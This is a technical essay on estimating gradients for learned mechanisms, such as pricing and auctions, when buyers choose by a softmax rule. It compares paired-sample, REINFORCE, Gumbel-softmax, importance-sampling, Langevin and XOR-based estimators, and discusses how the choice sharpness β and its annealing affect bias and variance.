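Nobody codes the formula for g by hand when θ is a large network. The usual approach is to write down a scalar whose derivative happens to be g and hand it to automatic differentiation. Ma and colleagues use

L = ½[u0(y) + u0(z)] + ½·stop[u0(y) − u0(z)]·β[u(y) − u(z)],

and minimise −L. The *stop-gradient* operator, written stop here, returns its argument unchanged but has derivative zero. *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) calls expressions of this kind surrogates, since their value and their derivative have to be read separately. In the example L averages 0.544 while the seller's expected revenue is 0.476, so a designer monitoring progress should plot the average of u0 and ignore L.

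If the programmer forgets the stop-gradient, the product rule adds

½β[u(y) − u(z)]·[∇u0(y) − ∇u0(z)],

which averages β·Cov(u, ∇u0). That is the response term with the designer's and agent's roles swapped, and it has no business in the gradient. In the example it adds 0.136 and makes the gradient 0.862. The price then drifts to about 0.66. This bug is easy to miss because training still runs and the price still looks reasonable. It disappears altogether if u0 doesn't depend directly on θ, so code that worked on such a problem can fail when someone reuses it for revenue.

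The samples need to be detached too. When the agent chooses from a list, automatic differentiation typically doesn't pass gradients through the sampling step anyway. But when the choice is a point in a continuum, the program may have computed y through steps that involve θ, and the software will differentiate those steps too. The designer would then count the agent's response twice, once through the samples and once through the covariance. *Numerical Integration on Bounded Domains via Learned Reflected Diffusions* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which the quantity being averaged depends on the parameters, as u0 does, and detaches the sampled paths before building its surrogate.

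### How the alternatives compare

Several other estimators target the same gradient. The table applies them to the posted price, with two draws each.

| Estimator | What it needs | Average (truth: 0.727) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | A menu short enough to list | 0.727 | 0 |
| Paired samples | Two independent choices | 0.727 | 0.86 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | Choices and the exact score | 0.727 | 0.11 |
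| REINFORCE, expected revenue as baseline | The same, plus E[u0] | 0.727 | 0.83 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | A listed menu, and u0 for mixtures of outcomes | 0.525 | 0.35 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.1 | The same | 0.723 | 1.02 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | Uniform draws and utilities | 0.613 | 0.37 |

### REINFORCE and its baselines

The general-purpose estimator is u0(a)·∇log P(a), plus ∇u0(a) when the payoff depends on θ. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) traces the name "score function method" to Rubinstein and Kreimer's 1983 work on simulated systems. In reinforcement learning it is called REINFORCE, after Williams (1992), and in other fields the likelihood-ratio estimator. It works for any distribution that can be sampled and has a differentiable log-probability. It is unbiased but reputed to be noisy, and *PyDPF* (2025), a software package for tracking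 hidden states, recommends it only when nothing better is available.

A softmax over a billion bundles fails the requirement, because log P(a) contains log Z. But a baseline gets rid of it. REINFORCE users commonly subtract from each reward the average reward of the other samples, which leaves the estimator unbiased because that average doesn't depend on the sample in question. With two samples, the baseline for y is u0(z) and the baseline for z is u0(y), so the estimate of the response term is

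½[u0(y) − u0(z)]·[∇log P(y) − ∇log P(z)].

Both log-probabilities contain the same −log Z, which cancels in the subtraction and leaves the paired estimator. The same cancellation occurs with K samples, where the algebra in Han and Hu turns the leave-one-out baseline into a batch mean with divisor K − 1. The "covariance trick" and REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline are therefore the same estimator for softmax choice, so more than three decades of experience with REINFORCE, including with its variance problems, apply directly to mechanisms.

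A baseline is meant to reduce that variance, but in the posted-price example, subtracting the expected revenue of 0.476 raises the standard deviation of a single draw with the exact score from 0.16 to 1.17. The increase comes from refusals, which happen 5% of the time and have a score of 9.526. Without a baseline, a refusal contributes nothing because it earns nothing, but with this baseline it contributes −0.476 × 9.526 = −4.5. The best baseline is about −0.076, which makes the estimator return 0.7267 on every draw, but finding it takes as much work as finding the gradient.

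Without a baseline, however, the estimator is sensitive to constant shifts in utility. If the seller incurs a fixed cost of 1 for every visitor, the true gradient doesn't change, but the estimator's standard deviation rises from 0.16 to 2.29. The paired estimator's standard deviation stays at 0.86 because constants cancel in u0(y) − u0(z).

The low figure of 0.16 also depends on knowing E[∇u] exactly. In their work on language models, Han and Hu distinguish centring with a sample mean (the baseline) from centring with a population mean (the score). Both give unbiased estimates of the covariance, but their variances differ. The population mean is available for a language model, which computes a probability for every possible next token. A seller of thirty goods doesn't have the probability of every possible choice, and so has to use the sample mean.

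### Differentiating through the choice

The Gumbel-softmax method takes a different route. As the opening section explained, an agent who adds Gumbel noise to β·u for each option and picks the best follows the softmax rule. The method keeps the noise but replaces "picks the best" with a second softmax, whose temperature is τ:

s = softmax((β·u + G)/τ).

The result is a mixture of outcomes, such as 0.9 of a purchase, that varies smoothly with θ, so ordinary differentiation works. The parameter τ controls how much the designer blurs each choice. It is separate from the sharpness β, which describes how the agent chooses.

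A larger τ blurs the choices more and biases the estimate, while a smaller τ makes it noisier. In the example, τ = 1 gives an average of 0.525, more than a quarter too low, whereas τ = 0.1 is nearly right on average but noisier than the paired estimator. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) found the same trade-off in simulations with many steps. At τ = 1 the estimates clustered tightly, but their average moved further from the true gradient as the simulation went on. Jeunen, Stavrogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn Auction Mechanisms via Gradient Descent*, encountered it in online advertising when they replaced the ranking of bids with a smooth approximation. With a small τ, the approximation follows true revenue closely, including the jumps that make gradient ascent fail, so they added Gumbel noise to the bids' scores to smooth the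 curve further.

A deeper objection in mechanism design is that the designer has to assign a payoff to mixtures of choices, and that payoff affects the gradient. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) notes that the true gradient depends only on payoffs at real outcomes. The relaxed gradient depends on payoffs at the mixtures in between. For example, if s is the fraction purchased, the revenue formulas p·s and p·s² agree at s = 0 and s = 1, the only cases that occur, but at τ = 1 they give gradients of 0.52 and 0.27. Revenue at least has a natural formula for fractional purchases, while a one-time production cost that depends on whether anybody buys does not.

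A variant called straight-through uses the real outcome to compute the payoff and the relaxed one only for the derivative. It avoids evaluating payoffs at mixtures, but it still needs the payoff's slope between outcomes and is still biased. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) shows that the bias doesn't vanish even when nearly all the probability is on one option. Wang and Bui studied ReinMax, a refinement that reduces the bias by using a more accurate approximation. After 50 epochs of training a network that compresses data into discrete codes, ReinMax's estimates had a standard deviation of 7.4, against 2.7 for plain straight-through. Wang and Bui reduced the noise with two variance-reduction techniques and got better training results than ReinMax, though they report that both versions are more biased than ReinMax in practice.

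When outcomes form a continuum, it may be possible to differentiate through the choice without bias. A *pathwise* gradient is the derivative found by writing the choice as a smooth function of θ and noise that doesn't depend on θ, then applying the chain rule. Suppose the buyer in the example can take any fraction a of the item between 0 and 1, at a price of 0.5 per unit. The choice has density proportional to exp(3a), and a formula converts a uniform random number into a draw from this density. The true gradient is 0.439. With two draws, the pathwise estimator has a standard deviation of 0.28 and the paired estimator 0.51, so the paired estimator needs over three times as many draws for the same accuracy.

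Two things limit this advantage. First, *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) states that the payoff must be continuous in the outcome, so the pathwise method would miss the effect of, for example, a fixed shipping cost that applies to any positive quantity. Second, the conversion formula is available for one good but not, in general, for a softmax over bundles of thirty, so the designer would have to differentiate through the whole sampling procedure. *Implicit Diffusion* (Marion, Korba and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do that for generative models, using a method that needs the derivative of the reward. For samplers that settle into a softmax distribution, it instead uses a covariance estimated from a batch of samples, and notes that this works even for rewards that have no derivative. The reward in that paper doesn't depend on the parameters, so the gradient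 has no direct term.

A designer can also combine exact summation with sampling. If an agent picks one of four delivery plans and then a quantity, summing over the plans and sampling only the quantities removes part of the noise for little extra computation. *Revisiting Mixture Policies in Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic* (2026) sums over the discrete part of robot-style control policies to avoid a likelihood-ratio estimate of it.

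### Reweighting choices from another distribution

Importance sampling draws outcomes from a convenient distribution q and weights each outcome a by exp(β·u(a))/q(a) to correct for the difference between q and the softmax distribution. The self-normalised version divides the weights by their sum, so it doesn't need Z either. It then computes the direct term and the covariance as weighted averages.

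Dividing by a random sum biases the estimate, though the bias shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose two options, "buy" and "walk away", are sampled uniformly with two draws. Half of all samples contain both options, and the weights then reproduce the softmax probabilities exactly, so the estimate is 0.727. A quarter contain only purchases, which gives 1, and a quarter contain only refusals, which gives 0. The average estimate is therefore 0.613, below the exact value of 0.727.

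The more serious problem is that uniform draws rarely produce bundles the buyer would choose. With ten goods like the one in the example, a thousand uniformly drawn bundles are equivalent to about 2.5 real choices by the usual measure of effective sample size, which falls when a few large weights dominate. With thirty goods, it takes about 60 million draws to match one real choice.

Importance sampling makes more sense for reusing old samples. After a small step in θ, the old choices come from nearly the right distribution, and weights of exp(β·(u_new − u_old)) correct for the difference. A price rise from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the weight on a purchase by only about 10%. Han and Hu study this in language models, where the model that generated the responses differs slightly from the one being trained. Over a long response the small differences multiply, and the weights can span several orders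 of magnitude, so practitioners cap them. With capped weights, adding a constant to every reward changes the estimated gradient. Han and Hu prevent this by estimating the covariance between the reward and the weighted score, which equals the true gradient when nothing is capped. A seller who reuses last week's simulated buyers and caps the weights would have the same reason to centre u0, since otherwise a fixed cost could change the price.

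## How are choices sampled when there are too many outcomes to list?

The paired estimator needs two softmax choices from each buyer, and the designer can draw them from a full list of outcomes only if the list is short. With ten goods, the 1,024 all-or-nothing bundles are manageable. But if the seller also offers lotteries that give each good with a probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, the list grows to about 26 billion outcomes.

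Listing only some of the outcomes can reduce the seller's revenue. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a buyer values each of m goods at 0 or 1 with equal chance. The seller does best by charging 1 per good, and every buyer then takes exactly the goods it values. A menu needs all 2^m bundles to reproduce this, because each bundle is some buyer's choice, whereas a pricing rule needs only m prices. The menus they gave to a competing method had 832 entries for ten goods and 1,472 for twenty, but twenty goods make over a million bundles.

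### Following the slope of the buyer's utility

Langevin dynamics, a method from physics, draws from a softmax over a continuum without computing any probabilities. It starts at some outcome y and repeats the update

y ← y + η·∇ₐu(y; θ) + √(2η/β)·ε,

where η is a small step size and ε is a fresh standard normal draw for each good. The first part moves the outcome towards what the buyer likes, and the second adds noise, with less noise for sharper buyers. The gradient ∇ₐu is taken with respect to the outcome, not θ. Z disappears because log q(a) = β·u(a; θ) − log Z, and log Z is the same for every outcome, so it has no slope in a.

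Suppose the seller charges θa² for a probability a of receiving the item, and the buyer values the item at 0.8. The buyer's utility is 0.8a − θa². At θ = 0.8 this is highest at a = 0.5, and at β = 100 the buyer's choices follow a bell curve around 0.5 with variance 1/(2θβ) = 0.00625. The edges at 0 and 1 are about six standard deviations away, so they have almost no effect. At y = 0.2 the slope of the utility is 0.48, so a chain with η = 0.03 moves up by 0.0144 and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0245.

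The noise has this size because it must balance the pull towards the favourite. Each step shrinks the distance from 0.5 by 4.8%, which removes about 9.4% of the variance, and the noise adds 0.0006 back. These effects balance at a variance of 0.0064, close to the correct 0.00625. The difference comes from the step size and vanishes as η goes to zero.

That 2.5% error in variance leads to a 5% error in the gradient of revenue in θ. The true gradient is −0.25, the sum of a direct term of 0.256 and a response term of −0.506. A chain with η = 0.03 gives −0.262 however long it runs, because the excess variance makes the response term larger in magnitude and barely changes the direct term. At η = 0.01 the gradient error is 1.6%. A standard remedy, the Metropolis correction, removes the step-size error by accepting or rejecting each move according to a ratio of densities in which Z cancels, but it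 needs extra utility evaluations.

### Keeping the chains between updates

Training changes θ thousands of times, and each change alters the distribution the chains should be sampling. Restarting the chains after every change takes a lot of computation. In the example, chains that start from uniform draws and run for only two steps give an average gradient of −5.6, twenty-two times too large, because the choices are still too spread out. The error from the uniform start takes nearly sixty steps to fall below a tenth of the true gradient.

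Ma and colleagues instead keep the chains between updates, a technique they call continuous sampling. For each type in the training set, they store two choices, y and z, and after each update of θ they run a few Langevin steps starting from the stored choices. Because θ has moved only slightly, the old choices still nearly follow the new softmax distribution. If θ falls from 0.80 to 0.79 in the example, even choices that are not updated at all give −0.244, while the true value is −0.256. The two chains use separate noise because the paired estimator requires independent choices.

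In 2008, Tijmen Tieleman introduced the same shortcut for Boltzmann machines, called persistent contrastive divergence, which continues the Markov chain after each parameter update instead of restarting it. Marion and colleagues also alternate sampling steps with optimisation steps, for a broader family of samplers.

With a single buyer, Ma and colleagues take two sampling steps per update on all 65,536 types, with a step size that falls from 0.03 to 0.01. With several buyers, they take sixteen steps per update, but only on the 4,096 type profiles in the current batch, so a typical chain is run about once every sixteen updates. For three buyers and ten goods, sampling took 1,061 of the 1,731 seconds of computing time.

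Persistent chains can lag behind their targets as θ changes. In the example, two steps at η = 0.03 close only about 9% of the gap between a chain and its target. If every update moved the buyer's favourite by 0.006 in the same direction, the chain would end up trailing it by about 0.06. The learning rate for θ therefore has to be small enough for the chains to keep up. Successive samples from a chain are also correlated, so about twenty updates of one chain give as much information about the average choice as one independent draw.

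Each chain also belongs to one type, so the designer can't draw fresh buyers at every update without starting new chains. Running many chains takes more computation, but running few risks overfitting to a small set of types. Ma and colleagues list this trade-off as an open problem and suggest that generative models might produce the samples directly. Berner's *From Discrete-Time Policies to Continuous-Time Diffusion Samplers* studies how to train such models to draw from a Boltzmann distribution without example draws.

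### Why convex prices help

A price is convex if each additional unit of a good costs at least as much as the last. When the buyer's value is linear in the outcome, a convex price makes utility concave, so the density exp(β·u)/Z is *log-concave*, meaning that its logarithm is concave and therefore has no separate peaks.

To see why this helps, suppose two chains start at different points but receive the same noise. The noise cancels when we subtract one chain from the other, so the gap between them changes only because the slope of utility differs at their current positions. With concave utility and a small enough step, this difference never widens the gap. In the quadratic example, the gap shrinks by 4.8% per step, so the starting point soon has little effect.

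Ma and colleagues prove that every truthful mechanism in which buyers never lose by taking part has an equivalent set of convex prices, so convexity doesn't restrict the designer in this setting. A bump in a price schedule doesn't help the designer, because a buyer who has linear values and maximises exactly can always do at least as well on one side of the bump. Ma and colleagues therefore build convexity into their network's architecture.

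Without convexity, a chain can get stuck. Suppose a buyer likes both a small lottery and the whole item, but the outcomes between them are worth 0.05 less. At β = 10, the density at the bottom of the dip is 61% of its value at the peaks. At β = 100 it is 0.7%, and at β = 512, the final sharpness in most of Ma and colleagues' experiments, it is less than one part in a hundred billion. A chain then stays on the side where it started. The estimated covariance reflects small movements around each peak but omits buyers switching from one peak to the other, which is the part of the response a seller most needs to know.

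Ma and colleagues tested this by using an ordinary network that doesn't guarantee convexity, and training collapsed in nearly every setting. They think the main reason is slow Langevin convergence. The test can't isolate that cause, though, because their method also relies on concave utility after training, when it uses gradient ascent to find each buyer's exact favourite.

Log-concavity doesn't guarantee fast convergence either. If the price is linear, the slope is the same everywhere, so the gap between two chains stays constant until one of them hits an edge. The pricing rule that Ma and colleagues learned for ten goods was close to piecewise linear. At β = 512, the chain for a buyer who is indifferent along one of the linear pieces moves only by noise. Crossing the whole interval then takes roughly 8,500 steps at η = 0.03 and 25,600 at η = 0.01, while the entire single-buyer training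 run has 10,000. Nearly indifferent buyers also respond most to a price change. Starting from uniform draws helps, because they are already correct for an exactly indifferent buyer, but the price keeps changing after that.

### The edges of the outcome space

The Langevin update doesn't keep a probability from exceeding 1. With a linear price of 0.5 and a value of 0.8, the slope is 0.3 everywhere, so at η = 0.03 the chain rises by 0.009 per step on average and would be near 9 after a thousand steps.

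The full version of Ma and colleagues' paper imposes the limits when it computes a buyer's final choice. The pseudocode for the training chains and the description of the training settings don't include this step, though the code may well do so. This matters because the natural ways to impose the limits give different samples. Clipping each coordinate to the interval from 0 to 1 is simplest, but in this example at β = 10 it leaves roughly 15% of choices at exactly 1, a value that should have zero probability. Reflection, which turns 1.03 into 0.97, avoids this buildup. A Metropolis step can reject moves that leave the cube.

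Clipping to a cube is easy, but existing methods for outcome spaces with non-convex constraints commonly rely on computationally heavy projection steps. *Fast Non-Log-Concave Sampling under Nonconvex Equality and Inequality Constraints with Landing* proposes a method meant to avoid these steps.

### What "unbiased" still means

The paired estimator is unbiased only if the choices come from the exact softmax distribution. Langevin choices don't, because of the step size, the lag behind θ, the treatment of the edges and any dependence on the starting point. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this in their pseudocode, where they call the result an "approximate unbiased-estimator". They give no bound on the bias after a fixed number of steps and report no convergence diagnostic for the chains. Ma's *Learning Revenue-Maximizing Auctions with Neural Affine Maximizer* extends the menu-free approach to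 another auction format. Its gradient estimators are also described as unbiased, but they may be biased wherever the samples come from chains.

For a single good, when the density is negligible at the edges, a quick check on the samples is to average a·∂u/∂a. Integration by parts shows that this average is exactly −1/β under the softmax rule, whatever the utility function. In the quadratic example that is −0.0100. Long chains with η = 0.03 give −0.0102, a small error caused by the step size, and the chains restarted from uniform draws give −0.111. Passing the check doesn't prove that a chain has converged, since chains stuck on separate hills can also pass it.

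### Bundles and random parity constraints

If goods are indivisible and the buyer must pick a definite bundle, a sampler has no gradient over bundles to follow. Sampling is still easy when values and prices both add up across goods, because the softmax over bundles of thirty goods splits into thirty independent buy-or-not choices. It becomes difficult when goods interact, for example through bundle discounts. In *BundleFlow*, Wang, Jiang and Parkes avoid listing every bundle by using an ordinary differential equation to generate a distribution over bundles. Researchers have also adapted Langevin dynamics to combinatorial problems. *Regularized Langevin Dynamics for Combinatorial Optimization* finds that applying it directly often explores too little, so it forces each move to cover a minimum expected distance.

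Li, Fink and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Optimization of Quantal Response Leader-Follower Games with Exponentially Large Action Spaces*, study games in which a leader (the designer) sets rewards and a follower (the agent) responds by the softmax rule. Their algorithm, XOR-Game, draws the follower's choices with a solver, a program that finds some outcome satisfying a list of constraints, and needs neither slopes nor chains.

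The algorithm gets random draws from a deterministic solver by adding random constraints. Suppose all 1,024 bundles of ten goods are equally likely. A random parity constraint might require the bundle to contain an odd number of the goods 2, 5 and 9, which rules out half the bundles. About ten such constraints leave a single bundle, which the solver finds. New random constraints give another draw. Unequal probabilities require a more complicated version that also discretises the weights.

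When the sampler succeeds, it returns each outcome with a probability between 1/δ and δ times the true one, where the user picks δ between 1 and √2. A smaller δ takes more solver calls, and each call can be slow in the worst case. Li and colleagues contrast this with Markov chain methods, which may need exponentially many steps. That exponential bound is also for the worst case, and convex prices over a continuum are far from that case.

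Their guarantee covers two kinds of game in which the follower's utility is linear in the rewards r. In the *zero-sum* game the leader minimises the follower's expected utility, including its random taste shocks. In the *distribution-matching* game the leader tries to bring the follower's choice probabilities close to a target. Both objectives are convex. For the zero-sum game, after T updates with K draws each, the expected distance from the best achievable objective is at most

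δ‖r₀ − r*‖²/(2ηT) + (η/K)(σ² + 2G²) + 2ηδ(δ² − 1)G² + 2(δ² − 1)GR.

Here η is the learning rate, r₀ and r* are the starting and best rewards, R bounds the distance between r and r* during training, and σ² and G bound the variance and average size of the gradient samples. More updates shrink the first term and more draws shrink the second. The last term shrinks only with a more accurate sampler, and at δ = 1.1 it is 0.42·GR. (Li and colleagues call this linear convergence, a phrase that optimisation researchers usually reserve for errors that fall geometrically, not as 1/T.)

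Neither game's gradient includes a covariance with a separate designer's utility. The zero-sum gradient is the average of ∇u, by the envelope theorem, and the matching gradient is a difference of two averages, as in a Boltzmann machine. The gradient of a seller's revenue does include this covariance, the response term, and revenue generally isn't concave in prices, so the theorem doesn't apply. The sampler could still help estimate the response term. The covariance can be written as an average over pairs of independent draws, and the sampler's probability for each pair is within a factor of δ² of the true one. If every pair's contribution has the same sign, as in the posted-price example, the response term under the sampler's distribution is between 0.83 and 1.21 times its true value at δ = 1.1. If the signs are mixed, the contributions can cancel and this bound no longer holds.

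On synthetic zero-sum games, Li and colleagues compared XOR-Game with a method that goes through every choice. The loss is the gap between the leader's utility at the solution found and its utility at the equilibrium.

| Number of choices | Loss, listing | Loss, XOR-Game | Time, listing | Time, XOR-Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ | 0.014 | 0.035 | 46 s | 196 s |
| 2¹⁶ | 0.018 | 0.034 | 500 s | 302 s |
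| 2³² | none | 0.081 | over 3 hours | 699 s |
| 2⁶⁴ | none | 0.080 | over 3 hours | 8,476 s |

Listing all the outcomes is more accurate when feasible, and for small games it is also faster. On larger synthetic games, XOR sampling took about 1 second to make 100 draws, while Gibbs sampling, a Markov chain method that changes one coordinate at a time, took 50 seconds.

Li and colleagues also used data from Avicaching, a 2015 programme in two New York counties that offered bird watchers points for visiting 50 neglected locations. They treated each choice as a set of locations to visit, fitted a softmax model to the recorded trips, and searched for rewards that would steer the modelled visits towards a target pattern. XOR-Game needed the fewest updates but took 24 hours, compared with 10 hours for Gibbs sampling. All the methods they ran to the end matched the target almost exactly.

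## How does the sharpness of the choice rule affect the gradient?

For a buyer who values the item at 0.8, gradient ascent on softmax revenue settles at a price of about 0.633 if β is 10 and about 0.757 if β is 100. The right price depends on whether the buyer is really noisy or is an exact maximiser whose choice is smoothed with softmax for training.

If the buyer's choices are noisy, the seller needs to know the true sharpness β to set the best price. A buyer with a true β of 10 buys only 61% of the time at a price of 0.757, so the seller earns 0.459 instead of the 0.533 it would earn at a price of 0.633. If the buyer maximises exactly, the best price is 0.8, but the price the seller learns using softmax is generally biased. Raising β in the softmax reduces this bias but makes the gradient noisier.

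### How far off the price is

The gradient of smoothed revenue is zero where exp(β(v − p)) = βp − 1. The best smoothed price is therefore log(βp − 1)/β below the buyer's value, and smoothed revenue at that price is p − 1/β.

| β | Best smoothed price | Smoothed revenue | Revenue if the buyer maximises exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.498 | 0.498 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.633 | 0.533 | 0.633 |
| 100 | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.757 |
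| 1,000 | 0.793 | 0.792 | 0.793 |

Smoothing can make the seller's best price too high or too low. At β = 1 the buyer's choices are so noisy that a third of visits end in a sale even at nearly twice the item's worth, so the seller overcharges, and a buyer who maximises exactly would never buy at that price. As β increases, the best smoothed price falls through 0.8 at β = 2.5 to a minimum of about 0.626 near β = 7, then rises back towards 0.8.

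The bias shrinks more slowly when the buyer can take any fraction of the item at a linear price. A smoothed buyer then takes, on average, about 1/(β(v − p)) less than the whole item, and the best price is about √(v/β) below v. At β = 100 this gap is 0.089, twice the gap in the all-or-nothing case.

Smoothing bias matters most when many buyers share the same value. Ma and colleagues usually stop at β = 512, but go up to 4,096 when a single buyer values each good at 0 or 1, where the ideal price per good is 1. A linear price would end up 4.4% too low at β = 512 and 1.6% too low at 4,096. With ten such goods, their trained mechanism earned 4.913, which is 1.7% below the maximum of 5. Smoothing bias alone could account for nearly all of that shortfall, although training error may also contribute.

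### The agent's loss has a bound, the designer's does not

An agent who chooses by softmax among K outcomes loses at most (log K)/β in expected utility compared with choosing the best one. The proof uses the fact that the softmax distribution maximises average utility plus 1/β times the entropy, an identity that *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states in its general form. Always picking the best outcome has zero entropy and scores max u. Softmax must score at least as much, so

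E[u] + H/β ≥ max u,

where H is the entropy of the softmax distribution. Entropy over K outcomes is at most log K, which gives E[u] ≥ max u − (log K)/β.

The bound is fairly tight for long menus. The loss is largest when one outcome is best and all the others are tied slightly below it. With 1,024 bundles, the loss can reach 4.44/β, against a bound of 6.93/β. With two outcomes, it can reach only 0.28/β, against a bound of 0.69/β.

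On a continuum, log K is infinite and the bound is useless. But if utility is concave and the agent picks a point in [0, 1]^m, the expected loss is at most m/β. Concavity implies that the loss at a is at most −(a − a*)·∇ₐu, where a* is the agent's favourite point. Integration by parts, as in the check on −1/β for a single good, shows that the average of this quantity is at most m/β. With ten goods and β = 512, the buyer loses at most 0.02 on average.

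Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Approximation*, measure a choice rule's smoothness by how much its probabilities can change, in relative terms, when utilities change. They prove that no rule with the same expected loss is smoother than softmax by more than a constant factor. When smoothness is measured by absolute changes instead, their piecewise linear rule is smoother for long menus. That rule also never picks an outcome more than a set amount below the best. But it gives some outcomes a probability of exactly zero and isn't exponential in utility, so the covariance identity doesn't apply to it.

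No similar bound holds for the designer's loss. Suppose the seller charges 0.799 to the buyer who values the item at 0.8. An exact maximiser buys and pays 0.799. At β = 100, the smoothed buyer purchases only 52.5% of the time, so expected revenue is 0.419. Compared with exact maximisation, the buyer loses 0.0005 in expected utility and the seller loses 0.38 in expected revenue. Raising β to 1,000 helps at this price, but the same problem returns at a price of 0.7999. When two outcomes are nearly tied for the agent, the designer's payoffs from them may still differ greatly, and neither K nor β limits that difference.

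What limits the designer's loss is that few buyers are nearly tied at any given set of prices. Hertrich, Tao and Végh (2023), in *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design*, make this precise for menus sold to one buyer, with values scaled so that they add up to at most 1. If the density of values never exceeds X, smoothed and exact revenue differ by at most

((K + 1)/β)·[(nX + 1 + X/β)·log(β/X) + X],

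where n is the number of goods and K the number of paid options. The proof splits buyers into those within about (log β)/β of a tie, whose share the density cap limits, and everyone else, for whom softmax rarely picks the wrong option.

For one good, one price and values uniform on [0, 1], the bound is 0.21 at β = 100 and 0.03 at β = 1,000. The actual gap between smoothed and exact revenue is far smaller. Even at β = 10, with a price of 0.8, smoothed revenue is 0.170 and exact revenue is 0.160. The bound grows with the number of options on the menu, and with a thousand options at β = 1,000 it exceeds 1, which is more than the seller could earn. The bound shows that the gap closes as β grows, but it is too loose to use for choosing β.

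### How the missing slope comes back

With values uniform on [0, 1], the naive slope is 1 − p and the true slope is 1 − 2p, so the response term must be −p.

For a buyer with value v, the response term is −p·βs(1 − s), where s is the probability of buying. Plotted against v, βs(1 − s) is a bump centred on the price. Its width is proportional to 1/β and its height to β, so its area is 1 at any sharpness. Averaging the response term over a population with density f therefore gives about −p·f(p), and exactly this in the limit as β goes to infinity. The limit is the true loss from buyers who leave when the price rises. For uniform values f(p) = 1, so the response term tends to −p, the direct term tends to 1 − p, and their sum tends to 1 − 2p.

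The smoothed gradient converges quickly as β grows. At β = 10 and p = 0.5, the direct term is 0.5000 and the response term is −0.4933, so the slope is 0.007 instead of 0. The best smoothed price is 0.503, and charging it to exact maximisers loses about 0.00001 of revenue per buyer. At the same β, the price for a single known buyer was 0.167 too low. The error is smaller in a spread-out population because smoothed buyers with values just above the price who fail to buy are offset by those with values just below it who buy.

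So a modest β is enough when buyers' values are smoothly spread, but the designer needs a large one when groups of buyers share the same value, such as exactly 0 or 1.

### Why a sharper rule is noisier

As β increases, the area under the bump stays the same, but fewer buyers fall under it. When β = 100, a buyer who values the item at 0.8 and faces a price of 0.8 buys half the time, and the exact gradient is 0.5 − 100 × 0.8 × 0.25 = −19.5. The paired estimator, which compares two sampled choices, returns 1 if both are purchases, 0 if both are refusals, and −39.5 if they differ. Its standard deviation is 20. At the same price, two sampled choices from a buyer who values the item at 0.9 would almost never differ, so the estimate would nearly always be 1.

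For uniform values and p = 0.5, the noise per buyer is as follows:

| β | Pairs that split | Estimate from a split pair | Standard deviation, paired estimator | Standard deviation, exact sum over the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.7% | −2 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 2% | −24.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | −249.5 | 11.2 | 6.5 |

A pair splits with probability of about 2/β and then contributes about −βp/2 to the response term. The average contribution is therefore about −p at any β, but the variance grows in proportion to β. Estimating the slope to within 0.01 (one standard error) takes about 12,000 buyers at β = 10, 125,000 at β = 100 and 1.25 million at β = 1,000. Summing over the menu cuts the variance to about a third, but the variance still grows with β because the remaining noise comes from which buyers are in the sample.

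If β is too large for the sample, the original problem returns. With 1,000 buyers and β = 10,000, there is an 82% chance that no pair splits. The estimate is then about 0.5, which is the naive slope, and the seller raises the price. Occasionally a few pairs split and the estimate is hugely negative. The average over many samples is right, but training on them is erratic.

Capping each buyer's gradient would make things worse. At β = 1,000, limiting each one to between −10 and 10 moves the average from 0 to 0.48, almost the naive slope. Capping the batch average does much less harm because it rarely reaches the cap.

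The variance doesn't always grow with β. In the earlier example, where the seller charges θa² for a probability a of receiving the item, every buyer moves a little when θ changes. The response term is about −2a² at the buyer's favourite a, which is −0.5 here, and the standard deviation of its paired estimate is about 0.7 at any large β. The variance does grow with β when prices are linear, because buyers then jump from one end of the line to the other. The prices Ma and colleagues learned for ten goods are close to piecewise linear, so the variance probably grows somewhat with β in their method too.

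Those prices were also less accurate where the signal was missing. For ten goods with uniform values, Ma and colleagues compare their learned prices with those of the Straight-Jacket Auction, which is proven optimal for up to six such goods and conjectured to be optimal for more. The price of the full bundle was 3.94, against 3.99 in the benchmark. The prices for one good alone were 1.22 and 1.17, against 0.91. No buyer values a single good above 1, so hardly any simulated buyer was close to purchasing one at those prices, and the response term contributed almost nothing to their gradient. For the same reason, errors in these prices cost little revenue.

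### Raising the sharpness during training

A low β gives a useful gradient far from the optimum, and a high β gives the right optimum. *Annealing* starts low and raises β as training goes on. (The term comes from metallurgy, where metal cools slowly, and papers that use temperature describe the same schedule as a decrease.)

Suppose the seller starts at a price of 0.9, too high for the buyer who values the item at 0.8. The gradient is −1.5 at β = 10, −0.004 at β = 100 and about −10⁻⁴¹ at β = 1,000. At β = 1,000 the gradient is too small to move the price, but a seller who starts with β = 10 can lower the price within a few steps and then increase β to sharpen the choice rule.

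Schedules for β differ a good deal in recent work. Ma and colleagues start β at 16 or 64 for the menu-based methods they compare against, hold it there for the first fifth of training, then multiply it by 1.15 every 2% of training until it reaches 512. This happens roughly halfway through training when β starts at 64 and 70% of the way through when it starts at 16. Raising the limit to 4,096 didn't improve the menu-based method in the experiment with values of 0 or 1, where its main problem was too few menu entries.

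*DiffAuction* (2026), which trains auctions for advertising space in AI-generated images, lowers the temperature exponentially from 0.04 to 0.0005 over 5,000 updates, so β rises from 25 to 2,000. It also caps the norm of the batch gradient at 10.

*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) trains menu prices at a fixed temperature of 0.03 (β of about 33) rather than annealing, with 3,000 sampled values per update. In most cases the networks converge quickly and then keep oscillating, though the final results depend little on the settings. I doubt that sampling noise alone explains the oscillation, because the same β and sample size give a standard error of only about 0.02 in the posted-price example.

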